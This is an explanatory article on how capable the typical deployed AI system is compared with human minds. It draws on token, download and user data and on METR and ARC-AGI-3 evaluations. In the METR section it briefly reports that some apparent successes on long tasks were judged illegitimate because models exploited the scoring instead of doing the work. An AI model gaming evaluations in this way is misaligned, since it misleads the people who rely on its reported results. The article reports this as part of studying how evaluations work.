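# How capable most deployed AI systems will be compared with human minds

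## What does it mean to ask how capable most AI systems will be?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that perform tasks for which people ordinarily use their intelligence, such as learning, solving problems and making decisions. These systems range in ability from phone keyboards that suggest the next word to programs that write and test software for hours without help. Most research and public argument concern the strongest systems, since new dangers and scientific results tend to appear there first. How capable most systems will be is a separate question, because the ability of the ordinary system can't be inferred from that of the best one. Very able systems can still become widespread, however, because a developer that has trained one can serve copies of it to a million customers and pay only for the chips and electricity.

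### The modest view and the capable view

The modest view is that the typical AI system will remain far less sophisticated than a human mind. Most AI would be single-purpose tools, features inside phones and appliances, and simple companions that people talk to for company over weeks or years. The main argument is economic. Much of what people want from AI is easy, such as transcribing a voice note or sorting photographs, and a buyer who needs only that has little reason to pay for a system that could also practise law. The modest view is compatible with superhuman systems existing, but they would be as rare among AI systems as supercomputers are among computers.

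The capable view is that the typical system will be a general intelligence at or above human level. Its defenders also argue from cost. Training a model is expensive, but copying it is nearly free, and one general system that handles any request saves a company from designing, testing and maintaining a hundred special ones. Computer chips are a precedent. Manufacturers put general-purpose processors into washing machines, which need very little computing, because a general chip made in bulk costs less than a circuit designed for the purpose.

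An economic model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) supports part of the capable view. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all cognitive tasks at human levels. The model ranks tasks by complexity, which the paper suggests measuring by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain threshold, which rises as technology improves. If complexity has an upper limit, machines can do every task after a finite time; otherwise, some tasks always remain above the threshold. Even if machines can do everything, the model doesn't determine which machine does which task, so it doesn't fully support the capable view. Easy tasks need little computing power by definition, so cheap, limited machines might go on doing them long after better ones exist.

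The same gap affects most predictions about AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, and when it reaches widely used products. Computer scientists typically forecast when it will first exist, so even a correct date for AGI doesn't determine how capable the typical system will be.

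Support for the modest view as a prediction is harder to find than support for it as a policy. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that society should prioritize tool-like systems over "agentic" ones, which act without human intervention. They propose this as a reform of an economy that they think rewards speed and profit over safety, which suggests they do not expect it to happen on its own. The typical system might also fall between the two views. It could be general but somewhat less able than a person, or better than any person at a dozen things and hopeless at the rest.

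### Models, systems and instances

In everyday talk, "an AI" can mean several things that need to be counted separately. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent boundary between "AI model" and "AI system". They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use those numbers). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. In a chatbot, these may include standing instructions, a search tool and a filter for unwanted content. A deployed system is one that people have put to use outside testing.

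An AI system's ability depends on the model, the components around it and how people prompt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that general-purpose models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Components can also lower ability. If a phone maker installs a strong model behind a button that only shortens emails, the resulting system is narrow, and anyone who judges the phone by the name of the model will overrate it. A Chinese court distinguished between model and system in a case over an application called AlienChat, which Sun and colleagues describe. The court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material and did not blame the underlying model, because it found that components of the system had elicited the output.

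One system may also use several models. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, give the example of ChatGPT, which at the time could run on either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The paper focuses on instances. An instance is one running copy of a system, roughly as a particular Boeing 747 is one copy of that type of plane. The paper ties an instance to its first user and to a context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once, so for most purposes an instance is a single chat session. The number of instances can grow without any new customers. If a user orders a personalised influence campaign, for example, one instance might create a separate descendant for every person on the target list. The definition leaves out memory, so it is awkward to apply to an AI companion that carries one relationship through hundreds of sessions. There it is more natural to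 count one continuing instance per user.

### Most of what?

A claim about "most" AI systems has no definite meaning until someone chooses a unit. An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that the world contains three kinds of deployed system:

- 1 billion phones have a small AI feature that processes 1,000 tokens a day, a token being a unit of text about the size of a short word.
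- 100 million people use a chatbot, at 10,000 tokens a day each.
- 1 million frontier agents are at work. These are systems built on the most capable models of their time that carry out long tasks by themselves, and each gets through 50 million tokens a day.

If each phone, chatbot account and agent counts as one installation, there are 1.101 billion installations, and about 91% of them are the phone feature. But the agents process about 96% of the tokens, at 50 trillion a day, compared with 1 trillion for the phones together and 1 trillion for the chatbot.

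If the phone feature runs for one minute a day, the chatbot for ten minutes per user and the agents around the clock, no kind of system has a majority of running time. To count by computing power, we also have to assume how much computing each token takes, for example 10 times as much for a chatbot token as for a phone token, and 100 times as much for an agent token. The typical system is the median, the one in the middle when all systems are ranked by capability, and it changes with the unit used to count them.

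| Unit of counting | Phone feature | Chatbot | Frontier agent | The median system is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installations | 91% | 9% | 0.1% | a phone feature |
| Running time | 29% | 29% | 42% | a chatbot |
| Tokens | 2% | 2% | 96% | a frontier agent |
| Computing power | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% | a frontier agent |

Even these rows depend on choices, such as whether to count parallel instances separately. The phone feature and the chatbot both work at 1,000 tokens a minute. At that speed, one instance would need 50,000 minutes to get through an agent's daily load, so each agent would be about 35 instances working in parallel. Counting each instance's running time separately raises the agents' share of running time from 42% to 96%, the same as their share of tokens.

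Counting users raises a different difficulty, because one person can use several systems. If everyone who uses the chatbot or an agent also owns one of the phones, there are 1 billion users, and about nine in ten of them use nothing stronger than the phone feature. A person who has the phone and the chatbot but no agent still gets ten of every eleven tokens from the chatbot. Money is not a neutral unit either, because the phone maker includes the price of its feature in the price of the handset, so a billion installations may bring in no recorded AI revenue.

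A supporter of the modest view who counts installations and a supporter of the capable view who counts tokens could therefore both be right about this invented world. The better unit depends on the purpose. Counting users, or perhaps the time they spend, is better for learning what kind of AI people meet in daily life. Tokens and computing power come closer to measuring the share of society's thinking done by machines of a given ability, but they are rough measures, since an agent may use many of its tokens rereading its own notes. Instances matter most for estimating how many separate artificial minds there might be.

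Once the unit is fixed, whether as installations or tokens, moderate errors in the example's figures would also leave the median unchanged. Phone features would process half of the tokens only if there were about 51 billion of them, some six for every person alive, and agents would make up half of the installations only if there were about 1.1 billion of them.

### Three kinds of definition of "human-level"

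The comparison with human minds is no more settled. Some definitions are based on paid work. OpenAI uses such a standard in its founding charter, and Sarma and colleagues adopt a similar one, under which a system counts as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. This standard is attractive because employers and customers already judge work every day. But as the RAND review concedes, the phrase leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. The problem of units applies here too, since most tasks, most hours of work and most wages are different quantities. Economic value is also a poor sign of intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. They also mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI by $100 billion in profit.

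Stricter definitions require success at every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about two of them. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can outperform humans at every possible task. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2047 and of the second by 2116, although the two should fall close together because occupations consist largely of tasks.

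Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap. They suggest that the framing of the questions may account for it, that respondents may have pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or that some may have answered about adoption rather than feasibility despite the instruction. This is an easy mistake, and Sarma and colleagues make it when they write that the estimate for full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability.

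In practice, a system that met an every-task definition of "human-level" would be well above human level. A system doesn't qualify while people still outperform it at any task, and by the time only one such task was left, it would be far better than people at nearly everything else.

Hendrycks and colleagues take a third approach, which is to describe a profile of abilities. Their standard is the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base the profile on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. It has ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storage of long-term memories, retrieval of those memories, vision, hearing, and speed. Each domain counts for 10% of the total, and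 a system that passes everything scores 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these scores are more useful for illustrating the method than for describing current systems.

A score of 100% is a higher bar than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. It is meant to represent a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested dimensions, and many actual graduates would presumably fall short on at least one. An ordinary adult's ability across most cognitive tasks, including the ability to learn new ones, is a more natural standard for comparing the typical AI system with the typical person.

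### Why a single ranking is partly arbitrary

GPT-5's profile is very uneven. It scored 10 out of 10 in reading and writing, 10 in mathematics, 9 in general knowledge, 7 in reasoning, 6 in hearing, 4 each in working memory, memory retrieval and vision, 3 in speed and 0 in long-term memory storage. The average is 57%. If only knowledge, mathematics, reading and writing counted, the same results would give 97%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give zero because one score is zero. All three figures are calculated correctly, and the choice between them depends on how far one thinks strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another.

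*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the plain average because it lets exceptional performance in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage. Speed adds 9 points to its total, yet Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions counts as general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads their standard strictly, as parity across the full profile, so any serious gap means failure whatever the average.

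The list of domains is a choice too. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the framework leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from a human list of sixteen that includes smell, touch and movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory and goes the other way. Its generality score is

G = 0.5 × (average score on the cognitive domains) + 0.5 × (score on the sensory and motor domain).

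A system that reasons perfectly but cannot sense or move would therefore score 0.5 out of 1. Both choices are defensible, depending on whether the subject is the mind alone or the whole creature, including its body.

If one system does at least as well as another in every domain, it ranks at least as high under any sensible weighting. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in all ten domains, so their order does not depend on the weights. Comparing a model with a person is harder because the scoring caps each domain at 10 points. A model that solves mathematics problems almost no graduate could solve gets the same 10 as a proficient adult, so its total can equal the ideal adult's but never exceed it. Without the cap, the model leads in some domains and trails in others, and the overall order depends on the weights.

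The answer also depends on whether the question is about a model alone or a deployed system with its tools. Developers often make up for a model's missing long-term memory by feeding it very long texts, and for its unreliable recall by connecting it to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality; long texts, for instance, don't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. This is a fair criticism of claims about the model, but it is weaker against claims about deployed systems, because people also rely on notebooks and libraries, and a workaround that holds up in use is part of what the system can do. If a workaround fails, that should show in the system's results.

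### Capability, generality, autonomy and person-likeness

How well a system does a task is separate from how many tasks it can do. *The Turing Trap* (2022) gives the example of an AI that may read mammograms better than a radiologist but cannot do the other 26 tasks in the job, such as comforting a worried patient or agreeing a care plan with other doctors. Such a system is above human level at one task but far less general than a human.

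The boundary between narrow and general AI has shifted as the technology changed. O'Neill and colleagues define narrow AI as a system that performs a single function at human level or better, and they report that most experts would still put ChatGPT in this class, alongside the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. That makes sense if "general" requires a human ability to adapt to new goals, but "a single function" is a poor description of a chatbot that people use to translate, write code and plan holidays. Sun and colleagues describe how definitions moved from task-specific models before 2021 to general-purpose ones. EU law now defines general-purpose models by their competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. A system can meet that definition and remain well below human level, which is one reason to treat generality as a matter of degree.

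Autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal without step-by-step direction, also varies separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading models outscore PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. But a system doesn't need goals of its own to answer exam questions, and a robot vacuum cleaner can work unsupervised for hours with almost no knowledge. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could satisfy an economic definition of AGI and still lack the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers. The ten-domain profile also excludes autonomous agency, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticizes it for not stating whether performing well in response to a prompt is enough.

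Person-likeness consists of traits such as a stable personality, lasting goals and a memory of the relationship. Some philosophers call a system with enough of these traits and flexible intelligence a digital mind, without claiming that it is conscious. A tool for checking contracts might outperform most lawyers without seeming like a person, while a companion with a name, a voice and a habit of asking about its user's mother might run on a very small model or on the best one available. On the modest view, most companions will be simple. This is a prediction about what companies will find worthwhile to supply, since a developer can move the same character from a weak model to a strong one overnight.

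## Which AI systems are in use today?

Real figures exist for several of the units in the invented example of phones, chatbots and agents. OpenRouter, which sells access to hundreds of models through one connection, has published token counts. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, counts downloads of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI reports how many people use its products and which model each plan includes. The typical system varies with the unit as much as it did in the example. The typical system by downloads is a small model that sorts or compares text and can't hold a conversation, while the typical system by tokens on OpenRouter is a general model that often writes software.

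### Tokens: the OpenRouter study

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send every request to the same address and name the model that should answer. OpenRouter forwards each request, returns the reply and records the time, the model, the number of tokens in the request and reply, and whether the model used an outside tool. The researchers, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had these records but not the text of the requests and replies. The records span about two years, and most of the analysis covers the 13 months to the end of November 2025.

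The researchers used a much smaller sample to study what people used the models for. OpenRouter runs about 0.25% of prompts and replies through an automatic classifier, which reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and attaches labels such as "programming" or "roleplay". The sample includes only customers who agreed to this in return for a discount, so it may over-represent cost-conscious users. The labels begin in May 2025.

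Proprietary models, which customers can reach only through a paid service, handled about 70% of tokens on average. The share handled by open-weight models had grown to about a third by late 2025. The study sorts these open-weight models by parameter count into small (fewer than 15 billion), medium (15 to 70 billion) and large (70 billion or more). Small models lost share to both other groups. The medium group barely existed until November 2024, when the Chinese company Alibaba released a 32-billion-parameter model for writing code. Developers kept releasing new small models, so the shift to larger ones was not due to a lack of choice among small models.

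This counts against the idea that buyers who can choose freely pick the smallest model available. It doesn't cover the other two-thirds of the tokens, because the makers of proprietary models rarely publish the models' sizes. Many popular proprietary models are the cheaper versions in their families. Early in 2025, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was one of the few models that accounted for most tool-use traffic.

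The study's clearest trend is the growth of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Their share of all tokens rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the study. That share includes every token these models handle, such as the user's own text, and not only the tokens used for reasoning. Reasoning models are not all frontier models. The one with the most traffic was Grok Code Fast 1, a competitively priced coding model from Elon Musk's company xAI, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

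Programming grew from about 11% of tokens to more than 50%. Aubakirova and colleagues date the lower figure to early 2025, but the labels start in May, so the rise they could observe took about half a year. Programming requests often contain whole files of code and routinely exceed 20,000 tokens of input, of which the classifier reads roughly the first 1%. On average they are three to four times as long as general requests, so if programming takes half of the tokens, it accounts for only about 20% to 25% of the requests.

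The paper also concludes that the median request is now part of an "agent-like loop", in which a model plans, uses tools and keeps track of a longer task. The same arithmetic weakens this conclusion, because the evidence consists of averages and shares of tokens, and a minority of very long requests can dominate both. Averages also hide what models do with the tokens. The average request grew to more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, so models read about 15 tokens for every one they write.

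Roleplay was the largest use of open-weight models, at about 52% of their tokens, or roughly a sixth of all tokens on the platform. Programming made up 15% to 20% of open-weight tokens. Nearly 60% of all roleplay tokens were labeled as roleplaying games, and another 15% as adult content. People do not use only tiny models for roleplay. Roleplay, casual chat and other entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of the traffic of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose open-weight models handled the most tokens.

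OpenRouter's customers are not typical of people who use AI. The paper describes them as leaning towards developers, whereas coding made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT use in 2025, according to The Information, compared with 36.9% for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Some of that difference arises because people who program with OpenAI's models often do so in separate coding applications. OpenRouter is also small next to the big chatbots. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in 2025, according to a Slashdot summary of OpenAI's usage paper. If each message and its reply came to 500 tokens, ChatGPT would process 100 trillion tokens in 11 weeks.

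The study leaves out models that people run on their own computers. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that these are most often small models, and that total use of small models may have grown even while their share on OpenRouter fell. Mozilla.ai, which makes software for running open-weight models, argues in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* that a service selling remote access is a poor place to look for models below 15 billion parameters, because developers design them to run on ordinary graphics cards or even ordinary processors. The company considers it "highly probable" that people use small models widely for tasks such as on-device translation, summarising, and processing private files.

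The objection is sound, so the OpenRouter trend doesn't show that small models are declining everywhere. But the post gives no count of local use, and it recommends Mozilla.ai's own product for collecting one. We need other data to estimate how common small systems are.

### Downloads: the case for small systems

A community article on Hugging Face (2025) covers the site's 50 most downloaded publishers, which account for 36.5 billion of the site's 45.4 billion downloads up to 1 October 2025. Where the model's size is known, 92% of downloads were of models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, and 40% were of models with fewer than 100 million. Almost all of these models would be at the very bottom of OpenRouter's "small" group.

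Most of the downloads were of models that do not generate text. Text encoders accounted for more than 45%. An encoder turns a passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and other software can compare these lists to find similar documents or decide whether a review is favourable. Generative models of the kind behind chatbots made up only 9.5% of downloads, while image models made up 21% and sound models 15%. The most downloaded generative language model had just 1.5 billion parameters.

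The mean size of a downloaded model has grown much faster than the median. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) tracks weekly downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Drawing on this work, Hugging Face (2026) reports that the mean rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, a roughly 25-fold increase, while the median rose from 326 million to 406 million. A modest number of people downloading very large models can raise the mean this much with little change in the median.

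Newer figures show the same pattern. TheCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) reports that models below 1 billion parameters had 83% of all-time downloads among those that declare a size, while models above 100 billion had about 1%. These figures match those in another Hugging Face analysis, published in August 2026. The earlier figure of 92% covers only the 50 largest publishers, so the drop to 83% is not a trend. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) adds that none of the 25 most downloaded models was released in 2026, and 13 dated from 2022. Programmers seem to have little reason to replace an encoder once they have built it into a working product.

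Downloads are a weak sign of use, so they don't show that more than four-fifths of AI in use is tiny. One small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, about 120 for each of the 13 million users that Hugging Face had in 2025, which is too many for people to have made by hand. Many companies test their software automatically after every change, and each test may start on a blank machine that downloads the model again. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* treats downloads as a useful sign of distribution and developer activity but not as a direct measurement of production use, partly because the public counts include automated jobs and repeat users. The totals also vary with the method. Longpre and colleagues' dataset contains 2.2 billion downloads, a twentieth of the figure in the community article.

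Download counts can also understate use. An app maker might download a model once and ship it inside an app to ten million phones, and the count would rise by only one. A cloud company might likewise download a very large model once and serve it to a whole country. The figures exclude proprietary models.

Small models also get more downloads because there are more of them to download. Hugging Face cites a comparison that adjusts for this by looking only at the ten most popular models in each size class. The median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the median model above 100 billion. The comparison leaves out models below 1 billion parameters, which get most of the downloads, but it suggests that developers who want a capable language model prefer small ones less strongly than the raw totals imply.

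### AI inside phones, feeds and cameras

People use much of today's AI outside chat windows. Phones have used small models for years to recognise their owner's face, sort photographs and predict the next word. In late 2023 Google began putting a small language model, Gemini Nano, into some Android phones, and it later added the model to the Chrome browser. In 2024 Apple introduced a language model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on newer iPhones, iPads and Macs to summarise messages and notifications.

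Counting the phones that have a language model doesn't show how often people use it, and features on a phone don't always run on the phone itself. Apple's software, for example, handles simple requests on the device and sends harder ones to larger models in data centres, so the same feature may use a small model for one request and a much larger one for the next. A count of installations would need a rule for classifying such features.

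Useful image models can be very small. Cloudsmith lists a version of MobileNet, an image classifier for phones and other small devices, with 22.6 million downloads in a month. It has 2.5 million parameters, about a millionth as many as the largest open-weight model released in the first seven months of 2026. MobileNet can only assign a picture to one of the categories it has learned, or serve as the first stage of a program that does something similar. According to the community article on Hugging Face, the second most downloaded model on the site classifies sounds. The seventh detects sexual images, presumably so that websites can block them.

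Recommendation systems may reach more people than any of these. When someone opens YouTube, TikTok or a shopping site, models estimate how likely that person is to watch, click on or buy each of many items, and the service shows the items with the best scores. Several such services have more than a billion users, at least as many as the most popular chatbot. No human editor could choose among millions of videos for a billion people, as these systems do, but they can't do anything else.

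A recommender usually runs in the company's data centres, so it might count as one deployed system even if it has a billion users. Phone features add far more installations. If a billion phones each had five AI features, that would make 5 billion installations, far more than the number of people with a ChatGPT account. The modest view is therefore probably right about installations today, although this conclusion is based on how common phones and feeds are, not on a census of AI systems.

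A supporter of the capable view could reply that nobody who asks what most AI systems will be like is thinking of face unlock. If the question covers only systems that people can talk to or instruct, it excludes most of these narrow systems, and chatbots become the natural ones to consider.

### Chatbots and their default models

ChatGPT has the best public usage figures of any chatbot. Cyber Daily's *ChatGPT answers 2.5bn user prompts every day* (2025) reports that it had about 500 million weekly users in July 2025, most on the free version. OpenAI's usage paper later that year reported more than 700 million users, nearly 10% of the world's adults. On 31 July 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company's models reached more than 1 billion active users and more than 2 million businesses, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes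 Daily Habit*. These are OpenAI's own numbers, and the 1 billion figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones because it covers the company's models, not just ChatGPT.

The typical ChatGPT user is a light user. In 2025, 700 million users sent 2.6 billion messages a day, an average of fewer than four each. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that six months after signing up, people who stay send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task, though the task count is cumulative and can only rise. Both increases were measured on consumer plans, which exclude much office work. OpenAI (2026) notes in its first-quarter data that leaving out business and education products and its coding tool, Codex, understates use at work and in education.

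For the question of capability, the most informative fact about ChatGPT users is which model answers them by default. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router, a component that judged each question and sent some of the harder ones to a reasoning model. A few days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

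Even after the increase, at least three in four people on either plan did not use a reasoning model on a given day. Because most users were on the free plan, the share of all users who did use one must have been below 16%. On OpenRouter, reasoning models handled more than half of all tokens within a few months. The two figures are compatible because developers send very long requests and pick models that can handle them, while a person who wants a recipe sends a line or two and uses whatever model comes up.

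Altman's figures describe a brief period. On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, to reasoning models. Their questions went by default to GPT-5.2 Instant, OpenAI's cheapest model according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* says the change affected hundreds of millions of people and criticizes it, arguing that people have learned to expect faster technology to be better, when with AI the opposite is often true. Some of the reasoning use in August came from the router rather than users' own choices, so reasoning use among free users probably fell after December.

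ChatGPT's default model has kept changing. In May 2026 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.5 Instant for all users, promising more accurate answers and fewer emoji, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports. By the autumn, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free and Go users were getting GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna is the fastest and cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, below Terra and Sol. It still answers when free and Go users press the "Think" button for harder questions.

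People on the more expensive plans get stronger models. GPT-6 Sol was becoming the default on Plus, Pro and the business plans, where users can choose how long it thinks. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, is available in ordinary chats only on Pro, Business and Enterprise, with usage limits. Plus subscribers can use it in Codex and in a separate product for longer tasks. The strongest and the most common versions of ChatGPT are therefore a generation and several price levels apart, although their interfaces are nearly the same.

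If free users are still the majority, as they were in July 2025, the median ChatGPT user gets Luna. The median message probably goes to Luna as well. If nine in ten users are on Free or Go, the others would each have to send nine times as many messages to account for half of the total. Most tokens could still go to other models, because a subscriber who uploads a long report and asks for extended thinking may use more tokens in one request than a free user does in a month.

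Luna, the free default, is less capable than Astra, but it is still a general-purpose language model that will answer questions on subjects as different as tax, poetry and rashes. OpenAI can replace the default for hundreds of millions of people at once, as it did in December 2025 and May 2026, without their buying or installing anything. By contrast, encoders from 2022 are still running inside other companies' software, and a phone keeps its hardware limits until its owner replaces it. If this difference persists, the typical chatbot could improve much faster than the typical embedded system.

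### The typical system under each unit

Computing power and running time are harder to assess than users or tokens. A count by computing power should favour larger models, but how strongly depends on the sizes of proprietary models, which are mostly secret, and on how much computing goes to recommendation systems, which token counts leave out. On OpenRouter, more than half of the tokens go to reasoning models, more than half to programming and about two-thirds to proprietary models. These groups of tokens may overlap only partly, so the table entry describes each trait separately.

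| Unit of counting | Typical system today | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of open-weight models | A narrow model with fewer than 1 billion parameters, often a text encoder | Large counts that agree on the pattern, but automated jobs inflate them and proprietary models are missing |
| Installations | Probably a narrow feature inside a phone or app | Weak; an inference from how common such devices are |
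| ChatGPT users | GPT-5.6 Luna, the free default | Good on the default model; the evidence that most users are on the free plan dates from July 2025 |
| ChatGPT messages | Probably GPT-5.6 Luna | Fair; depends on how many more messages paying users send |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | A proprietary model; more often than not a reasoning model; more often than not programming | Good for the platform up to November 2025, poor as a guide to AI use in general |
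| All language-model tokens | Probably a general-purpose model of unknown size | Weak; no common count across companies |
| Running time | Unknown; a recommender if time spent on feeds counts | Very weak |
| Computing power | Unknown; probably a large general-purpose model or a recommender | Very weak; companies keep the necessary figures private |

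## How do the systems in wide use compare with human abilities?

Researchers have compared the strongest AI systems with people in some detail, but have rarely done so for the systems most people use, such as the free version of ChatGPT or the small models inside phones. Results from the strongest systems are only weak evidence about a model that costs a tenth as much to run, so the widely used systems need their own comparisons.

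### Time horizons on software tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work by themselves, compares them with skilled professionals. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a "time horizon", the length of task that METR expects the model to complete with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model may finish much sooner, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

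METR hires specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. A long task might involve debugging a complex program in which each fix exposes a new bug. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable times. It then gives each model a set of tools and six attempts at every task.

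The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/b). Suppose that h is 12 hours and b is 1. The 80% time horizon is then only three hours. The model has a 92% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour one.

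A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and a model may always succeed at some and always fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks it tends to fail could avoid many of the failures.

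In February 2026 METR added a measurement for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first reported a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours for the model, but its file lists about 12 hours because METR corrected a statistical mistake in March. METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. On 8 May it added an early version of a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As of October, METR's results did not include the newer frontier models.

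The likely reason for the notice is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of the 228 take an expert eight hours or more. If a model completes most of those 31, its 50% point lies beyond nearly all the data, and the estimate depends on a few tasks. Cheating adds to the problem. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, which suggests that models exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

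Most adults could not do these tasks, so the best models are well above ordinary human level at this kind of work. The comparison with experts is less clear. METR takes task lengths only from successful attempts, so a time horizon doesn't show how often the experts failed. The experts also had little prior context for each task, like a new employee or a freelancer, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when scored holistically instead of automatically.

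According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), as of February AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. METR's figure of 12 hours is higher partly because it covers newer models and partly because it requires only a 50% success rate, which most employers would not accept from a programmer.

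### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

A model can pick up knowledge in training that helps it with programming. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents small games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. It receives no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the aim. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, and there is no limit on how long a model can think between actions.

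The ARC Prize foundation tested 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco for *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Each came for 90 minutes, had one attempt at each game, and earned about $130 plus $5 for every game solved. ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. In the published results for 25 games, however, only 145 of 342 attempts (about 42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of 14 solved another.

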